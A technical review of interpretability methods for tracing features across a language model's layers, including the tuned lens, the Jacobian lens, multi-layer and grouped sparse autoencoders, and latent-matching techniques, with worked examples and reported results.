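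The prediction results support the opening premise well, and experiments suggest that the tuned lens relies on information the model also uses. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's activation vectors. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the content of the ten most important directions at each layer with content from a different input. The change in the lens's predictions resembled the change in the model's more closely at later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens throughout. But each of these interventions compares the lens and the model at a single layer, so they don't show that a direction at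 one layer corresponds to a particular direction at another.

The inference from recovered predictions to shared content is much weaker. A change of coordinates preserves all the information, so it is reversible, but a translator only has to preserve what helps predict the next token. For example, the plural feature at "dogs" helps the model choose a verb later, but it may have almost no bearing on the next token. A translator could then discard it with almost no increase in training loss.

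Language models probably have many such features. Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update in Pythia 6.9B with the direction that would raise the prediction loss fastest. At least 95% of the time, the update pointed slightly away from that direction, so layers tend to improve the prediction. But the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, so no more than 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along that direction. The model also responded to directions that the lens hardly used. Removing even the least influential direction they tested changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

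Training can also reward a translator for being unfaithful. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model might represent "spider" at a middle layer, but not yet "8". A faithful translation would produce "spider", but the model's final answer is "8", so the KL divergence would be high. A translator that used signs of a question about legs to roughly predict a number would do better in training, but it would be doing a cruder version of part of the later layers' work rather than translating what the middle layer contains.

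### The Jacobian lens

To avoid this, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace the trained translator with a matrix that they calculate from the model. For each layer, this matrix estimates how a small change in the activation vector would change the vector at the end of the model:

J(l) = average of ∂x(L, t′) / ∂x(l, t)

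Here x(l, t) is the activation vector at layer l and token position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. A matrix of derivatives like this is called a Jacobian. Because attention and the MLPs are nonlinear, the Jacobian differs from one input to the next, so the researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. They then read the layer in the usual way:

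Jacobian lens(x(l)) = softmax(U · norm(J(l) x(l)))

The softmax only turns the scores into probabilities. If J(l) were the identity, this would be the logit lens. Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has one fixed matrix for each layer, but this matrix is not trained to match the output, and there is no offset. Because the lens includes later positions, it also picks up words the model might produce later, not just the next one.

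A test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the difference, using a question whose answer is "red" but which requires the model to think of Mars first. The Jacobian lens's top reading was "color" at first, then "Mars" and finally "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but gave meaningless word fragments in the lower ones. The tuned lens gave "red" from more than a third of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues say that it tends to "skip ahead" because it is trained to match the model's output. Given early signs of what kind of token the answer will be, it can report the most likely token of that kind.

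The model uses intermediate concepts that the tuned lens often doesn't show. The tuned lens may be right that the model had settled on "red" that early, but the researchers' interventions count against this as a general explanation. On questions with an intermediate step, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. The researchers also swapped one intermediate concept for another. Replacing "spider" with "ant", for example, changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

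Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, scoring each lens by how highly it ranked known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, and the tuned lens did worst overall, recovering almost nothing on two of them. This test favours the Jacobian lens, which they designed to find such concepts. When they instead scored the lenses on agreement with the model's next-token predictions, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. But the test on intermediate concepts is more relevant to someone looking for features.

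The Jacobian lens gives meaningful readings only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones mostly show the next token. The researchers don't know whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words, or have it in a form that the lens can't read. The lens relies on an average over many contexts, which could be a poor guide to what happens across so many nonlinear blocks.

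Even where the lens works, it covers only part of what the model represents. It has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it has no single direction for "prompt injection", which takes two tokens. At any position, about 25 of these directions are active at once in the middle layers, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activation vectors. Only a small fraction of the latents in the researchers' sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had decoder directions that aligned with the lens's, and the rest were mostly for syntax and other low-level functions. A map that works for the "spider" and "Mars" directions might therefore fail for most SAE latents.

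### Carrying a feature between layers

The translators do suggest a recipe for carrying features across. If A(l) and A(m) both map into the last layer's coordinates, we can go from layer l to the last layer and then back to layer m:

v(m) = A(m)⁻¹ A(l) v(l)

The offsets drop out because v is a direction. Researchers could compare the predicted direction with the decoder directions of a dictionary trained on layer m. (Lawson and colleagues use a related idea to train a multi-layer SAE on translated activation vectors.) But the recipe needs A(m) to be invertible. If A(m) shrinks some direction to a twentieth of its length, inverting it multiplies any error along that direction by 20. The prediction is likely to be least reliable for directions that matter little for the next token, because training hardly constrains what a translator does with them.

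The recipe also assumes the one-map claim. A lens builds its directions for all tokens at a layer from the same matrix. If the matrices for two layers are invertible, another matrix will carry every token's direction exactly from one layer to the other, whatever the model does. Finding such a matrix is therefore no evidence that a single map carries the model's features between layers. Testing that requires directions from another source, such as separately trained dictionaries, or interventions that check whether the predicted directions have the predicted effects.

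Different lenses can also give different directions for the same token. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's, while the Jacobian lens's directions were almost at right angles to both. The tuned lens's result alone would suggest that a token's direction hardly changes between the early layers and the last one, but the Jacobian lens's result contradicts this. The three sets of directions converged gradually and were nearly identical in the last few layers.

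The tuned lens's early translators were a poor guide to directions. When the researchers removed the offset, the tuned lens's predictions nearly matched the logit lens's. Its matrix was close to the identity in these layers, and its advantage came from the offset alone. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input there. That is slightly too strong, since its predictions still depend on the activation vector, but the correction it adds is the same for every input. As in the example where later layers add (3, 0), the prediction can improve without any change of directions. This result comes from one model, so translators in Pythia or BLOOM may behave differently.

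Gurnee and colleagues also compared the layers of the Jacobian lens using centred kernel alignment. This measure compares the similarities among a set of vectors at one layer with those at another, and rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the result. They found three blocks of similar layers, covering roughly the first third of the model, a long middle stretch and a few layers at the end. Within the middle block, the directions for different words keep much the same relation to one another, so a rotation might map them from one layer to another fairly well. Between blocks that relation changes, so no rotation would fit closely. The boundaries are less sharp in some models, and the researchers note that plotting only 25 of the layers makes them look sharper than they are.

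Another of their experiments, which used no lens, challenges the idea of a simple change of coordinates. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the embeddings of two country names, for example 70% of one and 30% of the other. They measured where the activation vector lay on the line between its positions for the two pure names. In early layers, it moved along the line roughly in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38 on the 100-point scale, it stayed near one end until the blend reached some threshold, then switched abruptly to the other.

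No affine map from the embedding to a middle layer could reproduce this switch, because an affine map always sends a 70:30 blend of two vectors to a 70:30 blend of the results. Blended country names never occur in real text, so an affine map might still be a good approximation for ordinary inputs. But the experiment shows that the blocks in between do more than re-express what was already there, and that an affine translator can't capture everything they do.

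### Comparing activation vectors directly

A lens doesn't have to map activations to the last layer, as translators do. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that compares activation vectors with one another. The researchers developed it for models that process images as well as text, which turn patches of an image into "visual tokens" and pass them through a language model alongside the text. In the main experiments, they trained only the small network that converts image patches into inputs and left the language model unchanged.

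LatentLens interprets a visual token by finding the text tokens with the most similar activation vectors. The researchers ran about 3 million image captions through each language model and stored the activation vectors from eight layers. They compared each visual token's vector with all the stored vectors by cosine similarity, regardless of layer, and used the closest matches as descriptions. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the top five descriptions fitted the image, and its judgements agreed substantially with those of human annotators.

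Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% by comparing them with the model's input embeddings, and 24% with the logit lens. The logit lens did especially badly in early layers, so a lack of readable output there did not mean that the content was missing. Some of the gap may arise because LatentLens gave the judge whole words from captions, which suit images, while the other two methods gave it single vocabulary tokens, some of which are only parts of words.

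The closest matches for visual tokens in the input and early layers came mostly from the middle layers of text processing, around layers 8 to 16. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the conversion network learns to produce vectors that resemble processed meanings rather than raw words. The method found sensible matches between vectors from different depths without any translator, which gives limited support to the same-direction claim. But comparing whole vectors is too coarse to show that individual features share a direction. The result also means that comparing only layers with the same number can miss matches, because an image feature at layer 2 may have its best counterpart in text at layer 12.

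## One dictionary trained on several layers

Training one dictionary on activation vectors from several layers at once tests whether individual features keep their directions across layers, which LatentLens can't show because it compares whole activation vectors. Each latent has the same encoder and decoder directions at every layer, so a single latent can represent a feature at all of them if the feature keeps its direction. If the direction changes enough, the dictionary either needs another latent for the later layers or reconstructs the feature badly.

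### A single dictionary for BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied this idea to BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Because the residual stream is a running sum, they pooled the vectors from all 12 layers and looked for one dictionary Φ that could rebuild them:

x ≈ Φα

Here α is the list of latent activations, which are non-negative and mostly zero. The method finds α for each vector by numerical optimisation instead of using an encoder, balancing the reconstruction error against a penalty on the size of the activations.

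Yun and colleagues averaged each latent's 1,000 highest activations at each layer and plotted the averages against depth. The curves were fairly smooth, with latents for the meanings of single words peaking early and then declining slowly, and latents for sentence patterns rising slowly and peaking late. The researchers conclude that the model carries a strong early feature to the last layer, with gradually less weight. The curves don't establish this, because the 1,000 highest activations at layer 3 and at layer 9 can come from entirely different tokens. A latent that was active at only one layer for each token could still have a smooth curve.

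Their examples also show that one direction can stand for different things at different layers. At layer 0, one latent responded equally to all senses of the word "left", including the left hand and the left wing of a party. By layer 2 it mostly responded to the verb, as in "he left the house", and by layer 4 its strongest activations were all on the verb. A simple classifier that used only this latent's activation at layer 4 distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

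Another latent responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest activations fitted that description at layers 4 and 6, where brackets and numbers were enough to activate it. The share that fitted rose to 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. A latent for African names fitted its description at least 99% of the time from layer 4 onwards. A latent can therefore have the same direction at several layers but respond to different inputs, so a label written for it at layer 10 may be wrong at layer 4.

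### The multi-layer sparse autoencoder

Lawson and colleagues did the same with an SAE, and measured how many layers each latent is active at for a single token. Their multi-layer SAE has an ordinary design and is unusual only in its training data. If a model has 12 layers, each token supplies 12 activation vectors, and the SAE is trained on them as separate examples, with no information about which layer each vector came from.

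The researchers first tried joining the vectors from all layers into one long vector, but abandoned this approach. It gives each latent a single activation for all layers, which doesn't show the layers at which the latent is active. The same set of activations must also describe both an early layer, which mostly holds the current word, and a late layer, which holds much more about the context.

In the main experiments, the SAE used the TopK rule with k = 32 and had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions (32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, the smallest model). The researchers trained on 1 billion tokens for most models, which included five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They rescaled the activation vectors and measured the reconstruction error as a fraction of the variance. Without these steps, the long vectors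 of the later layers would have dominated training.

A shared dictionary is informative only if it reconstructs the layers' activations reasonably well. The shared dictionaries left 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, 21% in Gemma and 30% in Llama. Replacing a layer's activation vectors with their reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in Pythia, 0.35 in Llama and 1.48 in Gemma, even though the researchers trained the Gemma SAE on 2.5 times as many tokens.

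They also trained separate SAEs for each layer of the three smallest Pythia models, with the same number of latents in each. Each single-layer SAE performed best on its own layer. The multi-layer SAE performed comparably to the matching single-layer SAE at each layer (they left out the last one, which mainly holds the model's prediction). It did so with a fraction of the single-layer SAEs' combined number of latents, which suggests that layers share many directions. But the dictionaries were so large that the single-layer SAEs may have had more latents than they needed. The multi-layer SAE also had more training data, because it was trained on a vector from every layer for each token, while each single-layer SAE was trained on only one.

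### Where a latent is active

Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on at later ones, because the residual stream preserves information. To test this, they turned each latent's activations at a token into a distribution over layers:

P(layer l | token t, latent j) = hⱼ(t, l) / (sum of hⱼ(t, l′) over all layers l′)

Here hⱼ(t, l) is the activation of latent j on the vector from layer l at token t. If the latent is active at one layer only, all the probability is there and the variance of the distribution is zero. The more widely its activity spreads, the higher the variance. The researchers also pooled each latent's activity over all tokens, and then pooled all latents together. They compared these variances in two ratios:

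aggregate ratio = (average variance for one latent, over all its tokens) / (variance over all latents and tokens)

single-token ratio = (average variance for one latent at one token) / (average variance for one latent, over all its tokens)

Suppose a model has four layers and its dictionary has two latents. Latent A's total activity across all tokens is split equally among layers 1, 2 and 3, and latent B's among layers 2, 3 and 4. This could happen because each latent is active at only one layer per token, with the layer changing from token to token, or because it is active at all three of its layers on every token.

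| | One layer per token | Three layers per token |
|---|---|---|
| Variance for one latent at one token | 0 | 0.67 |
| Variance for one latent, over all its tokens | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Variance over all latents and tokens | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Aggregate ratio | 73% | 73% |
| Single-token ratio | 0% | 100% |

The aggregate ratio is the same in both cases, so only the single-token ratio can show whether latents stay on.

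Over 10 million tokens, the aggregate ratio was between 54% and 88%, and the single-token ratio was on the order of 1% to 10%. So the model uses most of the dictionary's directions at many layers, but a latent is usually active at only a few layers for any one token. For example, on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", a large share of the active latents were active at only one layer.

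A single-token ratio within the reported range could still come from latents that typically stay active for two or three layers, because variance grows with the square of distance. In a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, the total variance is 11.9. With an aggregate ratio of 70%, the average variance for one latent is 8.3. A latent that is equally active at two neighbouring layers for a given token has a variance of 0.25 for that token, or 3% of 8.3. For three neighbouring layers, the figure is 8%.

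The aggregate ratio broadly increased with model size, which fits the finding that neighbouring activation vectors are more similar in larger models. Lawson and colleagues also counted the layers at which each latent was active on more than 10,000 of the 10 million tokens, but this count did not grow with model size as a share of the model's layers. Adding latents to the dictionary raised the aggregate ratio but lowered both this count and the entropy of the distributions, another measure of spread. These trends depend partly on the measure, so they are less firm than the low single-token ratio.

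### Why latents switch off

A latent may switch off because the model has removed the feature, but this can also happen when the feature is still there. TopK keeps only the 32 highest scores at each layer. If the lowest score kept is 2.0 at both layers and a latent's score falls from 2.1 to 1.9, its activation drops from 2.1 to zero, although the feature has weakened by only about 10%.

Growing activation vectors make this more likely. Because the SAE works on rescaled vectors, a feature whose own component stays constant gets a lower score as the rest of the vector grows. In GPT-2 small, where the vectors grow about fourfold over the layers, such a feature would end up with roughly a quarter of its original score. Features that later blocks have just written would probably displace it. Its latent would then be inactive even though the feature had persisted in the residual stream, as the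 update equation suggests. Measuring the projection v·x(l) at the layers where a latent is inactive would show how often this happens.

The feature's direction may also change between layers, so that a different latent activates. Lawson and colleagues looked for latents with similar directions by measuring the cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. They compared the results with a set of random directions and a set that included deliberate noisy copies, which produced a second peak at a similarity of about 0.5. The trained dictionaries had no such peak and looked only slightly different from random directions. In Pythia-70M, the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.275, compared with about 0.20 from the formula for the closest of N random directions.

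This makes it unlikely that the dictionary stores a slightly rotated copy of each feature for every layer, but it doesn't rule out larger rotations. A feature that rotated by 80 degrees between layers 4 and 10 would need two latents with a cosine similarity of only 0.17, too low for this test to distinguish them from an unrelated pair. The low single-token ratio is therefore compatible with the model changing its features, rotating them, or keeping them while stronger signals obscure them.

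### Translating the layers first

If all features change direction together from layer to layer, undoing that change before training should keep latents active across more layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this using the tuned lens's existing translators, which map each layer's vectors towards the last layer's coordinates. They trained new dictionaries for Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, applying each layer's translator before the SAE's encoder and the translator's inverse after the decoder.

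They expected latents to be active at more layers. The single-token ratio did rise, and plots for the example prompt showed a modest increase in spread. But the aggregate ratio fell to between 37% and 41%, so each latent's activity, pooled over tokens, covered a narrower range of layers than before.

Part of the rise in the single-token ratio may follow arithmetically from that fall, because the two ratios share a term. Multiplying them gives the variance at a single token as a share of the total variance. If the aggregate ratio fell from 70% to 40% while the single-token ratio rose from 4% to 7%, this share would stay at 2.8%. The single-token ratio would have nearly doubled without any latent staying active for longer.

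If a shared rotation were the main reason latents switch off, and the translators had undone it, both ratios should have risen. The result therefore counts against using the tuned lens to correct for drift. It is weaker evidence against the broader one-map claim, because translators don't have to align features that don't affect the next token. A map fitted to the features might do better. But if latents mostly switch off because they fall below the TopK cut, no change of coordinates would fully prevent it.

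Translation also had mixed effects on reconstruction quality. Unexplained variance fell in all three models. The rise in next-token loss from using the reconstructions halved in Pythia-70M, from 0.57 to 0.27, but doubled in Pythia-410M, from 0.41 to 0.83. The SAE's error is measured in the translated coordinates, but the model receives the vector after the inverse map, which can enlarge small errors.

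A more flexible option is to learn the maps together with the dictionary. *SharedSAE* (2026) does this across language models rather than layers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder around one shared dictionary, and researchers can later attach a new model while keeping the dictionary fixed. A good fit shows that the models have latents in common, but it doesn't test the same-direction claim, because the encoders and decoders can compensate for differences in direction. Crosscoders similarly allow directions to differ between the layers of one model.

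### One dictionary for each group of layers

Features may keep their directions over a few layers but not over the whole model. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE for each group of neighbouring layers in three Pythia models. To form the groups, they measured the average angle between the activation vectors at each pair of layers over 10 million tokens, then repeatedly merged the closest groups.

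The researchers' groupings imply that even the closest two layers are about 34 degrees apart in Pythia-160M, 28 degrees in Pythia-410M and 25 degrees in Pythia-1B. These angles equal cosine similarities of roughly 0.83, 0.88 and 0.91, so the closest layers are more alike in the larger models. The most distant layers are between 81 and 86 degrees apart, almost at right angles. The researchers left out the last layer because its reconstruction errors followed a different pattern.

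To choose the number of groups, they averaged the largest angle within each group across all the groups. Reconstruction worsened faster once this average exceeded about 36 degrees, so they used the smallest number of groups that kept it below that. One SAE for all the layers saved the most compute but had the worst reconstructions and damaged the model's predictions the most. Lawson and colleagues got more favourable results with a fully shared dictionary. The dictionaries here had 16 latents per dimension, compared with 64 in theirs, and the shared SAE processed no more activation vectors than a single-layer one, so it had less capacity and less training for each layer.

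Each grouped SAE trained on 1 billion vectors, drawn at random from the layers in its group. Compared with using a full-sized SAE for every layer, grouping increased the unexplained variance by about 1.5 percentage points. Replacing activations with the grouped SAEs' reconstructions raised the prediction loss by about 0.6 percentage points more than using the full-sized SAEs' reconstructions. The researchers also compared the grouped SAEs with a separate, smaller SAE for every layer, using the same total training compute.

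| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute saved | Unexplained variance, grouped SAEs | Unexplained variance, smaller SAEs | Rise in loss, grouped SAEs | Rise in loss, smaller SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 6 | 42.5% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | 9 | 53.3% | 13.8% | 14.6% | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 15 | 6 | 53.7% | 18.2% | 18.8% | 6.4% | 8.1% |

The comparison with smaller SAEs is the most useful for the same-direction claim. In Pythia-410M, a grouped SAE has 16,384 latents for two to four layers, while each smaller SAE has about 6,400 for one layer. If neighbouring layers shared no directions, a grouped SAE would have to divide its latents among its layers, which would also leave about 6,400 per layer on average. The grouped SAEs did better than the smaller ones despite being trained on fewer vectors from each layer, so some of their latents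 were probably useful at more than one layer. Their advantage in unexplained variance is small, though, which suggests that the sharing is far from complete.

The improvement in unexplained variance depended on grouping the layers by angle. With evenly spaced groups, the unexplained variance was 11.4%, 14.5% and 18.9% in the three models, almost the same as with the smaller SAEs. The rise in loss depended less on how the layers were grouped. Evenly spaced groups did better than the smaller SAEs on this measure in all three models, and in Pythia-160M their rise of 5.4% was also lower than that of the angle-based groups. An automated test of how well a language model could explain the latents found little difference between grouped and single-layer SAEs.

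Ghilardi and colleagues also found that latents were usually most active at one layer in a group but often active at neighbouring layers too, more so in larger models and in the early layers. They pooled activity over 1 million tokens, so these distributions across layers resemble the aggregate ratio and don't show that a latent stays on from one layer to the next at the same token.

### Starting from a neighbour's dictionary

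Researchers can also give each layer its own dictionary but start its training from the finished dictionary of an adjacent layer. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160M in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (2024). They first trained an SAE from scratch on each of the 12 layers, using 1 billion tokens per SAE, and applied each one unchanged to every other layer.

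The unchanged SAEs worked partly on neighbouring layers, and better on the layer before their own than on the layer after. One would expect this if blocks mostly add features, because an SAE for layer 7 would have latents for most of what layer 6 contains, but an SAE for layer 6 would lack latents for whatever the next block introduces. The researchers cite the smaller angles between neighbouring layers, which explain why the SAEs transfer at all but not why they transfer better in one direction. They say the unchanged SAEs may be too unreliable for practical use.

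Further training on the new layer largely solved this. After 100 million tokens, a tenth of the original amount, the adapted SAEs reconstructed their layers about as well as SAEs trained from scratch, and sometimes better. Starting from the later layer's dictionary gave consistently better reconstructions than starting from the earlier one's. The researchers report that total training steps fell by 46% when starting from the later layer and 42% when starting from the earlier one. Some of the advantage may reflect more training, since an adapted SAE builds on the billion tokens its neighbour trained on as well as its own.

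Many latents hardly changed during this further training. Latents at the same position in both dictionaries often had the same most strongly activating tokens and the same effects on the output scores, especially among the latents easiest to interpret. The researchers call this "feature transfer". It makes a feature easier to follow through the model, since latent 512 at one layer has a definite relation to latent 512 at the next.

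But the match is poor evidence that the model represents the feature in the same way at both layers. A latent may have stayed where it was because its old direction was good enough, even though training from scratch would have found a better one. Dictionaries that share a random seed have the same problem, but it is worse here because the starting directions are already useful. The researchers warn that inherited latents may also prevent the SAE from finding features specific to the new layer.

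### Choosing a layer for each token

Grouped SAEs draw their training vectors from the layers at random. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, instead train a small extra component, a router, to choose one layer for each token. Their method, RouteSAE, adds up the activation vectors from all the candidate layers and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix W, which gives each layer a score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

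p = softmax(W · (sum of x(l) over the candidate layers))

The router selects the layer with the highest probability, multiplies that layer's activation vector by the probability, and passes it to a single TopK SAE. The reconstruction loss includes only that vector.

The researchers trained RouteSAE on layers 3 to 11 of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 16,384 latents and about 100 million tokens. They mainly compared it with an ordinary TopK SAE on layer 11. They report that, with 64 active latents per token, RouteSAE had 22.5% more interpretable features and a 22.3% higher interpretability score. Its reconstructions were somewhat worse, with a normalised error of about 0.18 compared with 0.15, though they caution that SAEs with different inputs aren't directly comparable on this measure.

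The interpretability figures are uncertain. The count includes only latents with activations above a threshold of 15, and the scores come from GPT-4o's ratings of 100 latents per SAE, which Shi and colleagues call indicative. They also tried a random router, which scored higher than the single-layer SAE but lower than RouteSAE, so part of the improvement comes from using several layers. Earlier layers may contain more features for single words, which are easy to describe, and a dictionary that includes them could score higher than one for layer 11 even if the layers shared no features. Averaging the scores of separate SAEs on layers 3 to 11 would have tested this.

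Replacing the model's activations with RouteSAE's reconstructions also damaged its predictions less than using the single-layer SAE's reconstructions did. But RouteSAE replaced activations at whichever layer the router chose, while the single-layer SAE always replaced them at layer 11, so the difference could come from the layers as well as the dictionaries.

The router most often selected layers near the two ends of its range. Shi and colleagues link this to Yun and colleagues' finding that word-level features peak in early layers and more abstract ones in late layers. However, the router is trained to reduce reconstruction error, so it may select layers that are easy to reconstruct over those where features are strongest. A low probability also reduces the error, because it shrinks the vector that the SAE has to reconstruct. If the SAE's output shrinks in proportion, halving the probability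 cuts the squared error to a quarter.

Choosing one layer per token can miss features even if each latent is active at only one layer, because different features of the same token can peak at different layers. If the word-level meaning of "left" is clearest at layer 4 and the pattern of the whole sentence at layer 10, the router can't select the best layer for both. Because the SAE receives only one layer per token, its activations also can't show whether a feature persists from one layer to another. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not yet well suited to finding features that extend across layers.

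## Matching the features of separately trained dictionaries

Researchers can also look for shared features without training a new dictionary. They pair latents from the separate dictionaries already trained for each layer, either by comparing the dictionaries' weights or by recording which latents activate on the same tokens.

### SAE Match and parameter folding

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced SAE Match in *Mechanistic Permutability*. The method matches features by comparing weights and needs no text. They used it mainly on the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer. These are JumpReLU SAEs, so each latent has its own threshold θ.

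The method starts with parameter folding, which moves the thresholds into the weights:

folded encoder direction = encoder direction / θ

folded decoder direction = θ × decoder direction

folded threshold = 1

Folding doesn't change the SAE's output. A latent with a threshold of 3 and a score of 6 contributes 6 times its decoder direction. After folding, its score is 2, which still exceeds the new threshold of 1, and its decoder direction is three times as long, so it contributes the same amount. But the length of the decoder direction now reflects how strongly the latent activates. Balagansky and colleagues found that the average threshold grows with depth, as does the length of the activation vectors.

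SAE Match then gives every latent at layer l exactly one partner at layer m, choosing the partners that minimise

total distance = sum over all i of |d(l, i) − d(m, p(i))|²

Here d(l, i) is the folded decoder direction of latent i at layer l, and p(i) is the number of its partner at layer m. Finding the best pairing is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve without trying every possible pairing. The main experiments also compared encoder weights and offsets. In a test on layers 19 and 20, decoder directions alone worked about as well as all three together, while encoder directions alone worked poorly.

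Each squared distance expands to |a|² + |b|² − 2a·b. Every pairing uses each latent once, so the squared lengths always add up to the same total, and only the dot products affect which pairing is best. If all the latents at a layer had the same threshold and equally long decoder directions, folding would multiply every dot product by the same number and the best pairing would stay the same. So when latents are matched by decoder directions alone, folding changes the pairing only by giving more weight to pairs of latents with high thresholds, and can't improve it by correcting for the growth of activation vectors.

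### A three-latent example

Suppose one layer has latents for French text, legal terms and dates, with thresholds of 3, 2 and 1. The next layer has latents for legal terms, French dates and other French text, with thresholds of 2, 3 and 1. All the decoder directions have length 1 before folding. The table gives the folded directions and the squared distance between each pair.

| | Legal terms (0, 2, 0) | French dates (2.4, 0, 1.8) | Other French text (0.8, 0, −0.6) |
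|---|---|---|---|
| French text (3, 0, 0) | 13 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Legal terms (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| Dates (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The best pairing matches legal terms with legal terms, French text with French dates, and dates with other French text, for a total distance of 0 + 3.6 + 3.2 = 6.8. Swapping the last two partners would give 11.6. The method therefore matches the latent for dates with one that points partly the opposite way, at a cosine similarity of −0.6, because French text and French dates both have high thresholds and matching them reduces the total distance most. Without folding, the method would match French text with other French text, and dates with French dates.

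The French latent split in two and no general latent for dates remains, but neither result shows this. A one-to-one pairing can't show a split or a merger, because each latent can have only one partner. It also pairs a newly created feature with whichever latent is left over. A large distance can indicate that a match is poor, but not whether the cause is a split, a merger or a new feature. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one to one.

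Requiring one-to-one pairs sometimes makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this for two SAEs with different seeds, the set of matched latents was about 98% the same as with nearest neighbours. But both SAEs were trained on the same layer, so the model could not have split or merged features between them. For comparisons across layers, *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses optimal transport, which can divide one latent's weight among several partners. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) also uses optimal transport, with simplified models of splitting and absorption.

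### What SAE Match found in Gemma 2

To test whether matched latents have the same meaning, Balagansky and colleagues followed 100 latents along paths spanning 16 layers. GPT-4o mini compared the published descriptions of the matched latents and labelled each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. Each experiment involved about 1,600 comparisons. GPT-4o mini labelled almost no pairs the same in the early layers, but the number rose after layer 10, and folding improved the ratings.

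The researchers mainly blame uneven sparsity for the early failure. Their dictionary for layer 2 has an average of 141 active latents per token, the one for layer 3 has 59, and the one for layer 4 has 125. On a token with these average counts, at least 82 of the 141 latents active at layer 2 must have an inactive partner at layer 3. When the researchers chose dictionaries with more similar sparsity, the matches predicted the next layer's activation vectors much better. But uneven sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the original dictionaries for layers 5 to 10 all have between 68 and 77 active latents, and the judge found few matches there too.

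They also suggest that early latents respond to more mixtures of unrelated things, which makes short descriptions unreliable. Matched latents in the early layers still activated together some of the time, which supports this explanation. The matches may be better than the judge's labels indicate.

Matches also got worse as the distance between layers grew. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the researchers matched each layer directly with all later ones. Similarity in meaning declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. They also built long-range matches by chaining the matches between neighbouring layers. This worked reasonably well over short distances, especially in later layers, but over longer distances the results diverged from direct matching. Errors accumulate in a chain. If 90% of matches were right at each step and errors never cancelled out, 59% would be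 right after five steps.

In another experiment, they skipped a block of the model and used the matches to approximate its output. They encoded the activation vector with one layer's SAE, reordered the latents according to the matches, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. After layer 10 this did little damage to the model's predictions. However, passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked at least as well. The experiment therefore mostly confirms that activation vectors at neighbouring layers are similar, as Belrose and colleagues found when they removed single layers from Pythia.

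There was also no seed control, and the shared seed of the Gemma Scope dictionaries may account for some of the agreement.

### Matching by co-activation

Comparing activations tests the same-inputs claim more directly. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and recorded the activations of 24,576 latents at each of its 12 layers. For every pair of latents at adjacent layers, about 6 billion pairs in all, they calculated four measures:

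- Pearson correlation: how closely the two activations rise and fall together.
- Jaccard similarity: how often both are active, as a share of the times at least one is.
- Sufficiency: how often the later latent is active when the earlier one is.
- Necessity: how often the earlier latent is active when the later one is.

A latent counted as passed through if its correlation with some latent at the next layer was at least 0.95. One chain of latents for "panic" ran from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer. In later layers this share rose to 80%, and only about a fifth of latents passed through.

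The cut-off of 0.95 is strict. The researchers chose it by reading descriptions of paired latents and looking for the correlation at which the two seemed equivalent. A latent for long number sequences at layer 8 had a correlation of 0.82 with one for phone numbers at layer 9. If neither had a closer match, they would count as one feature disappearing and another appearing, although they are clearly related.

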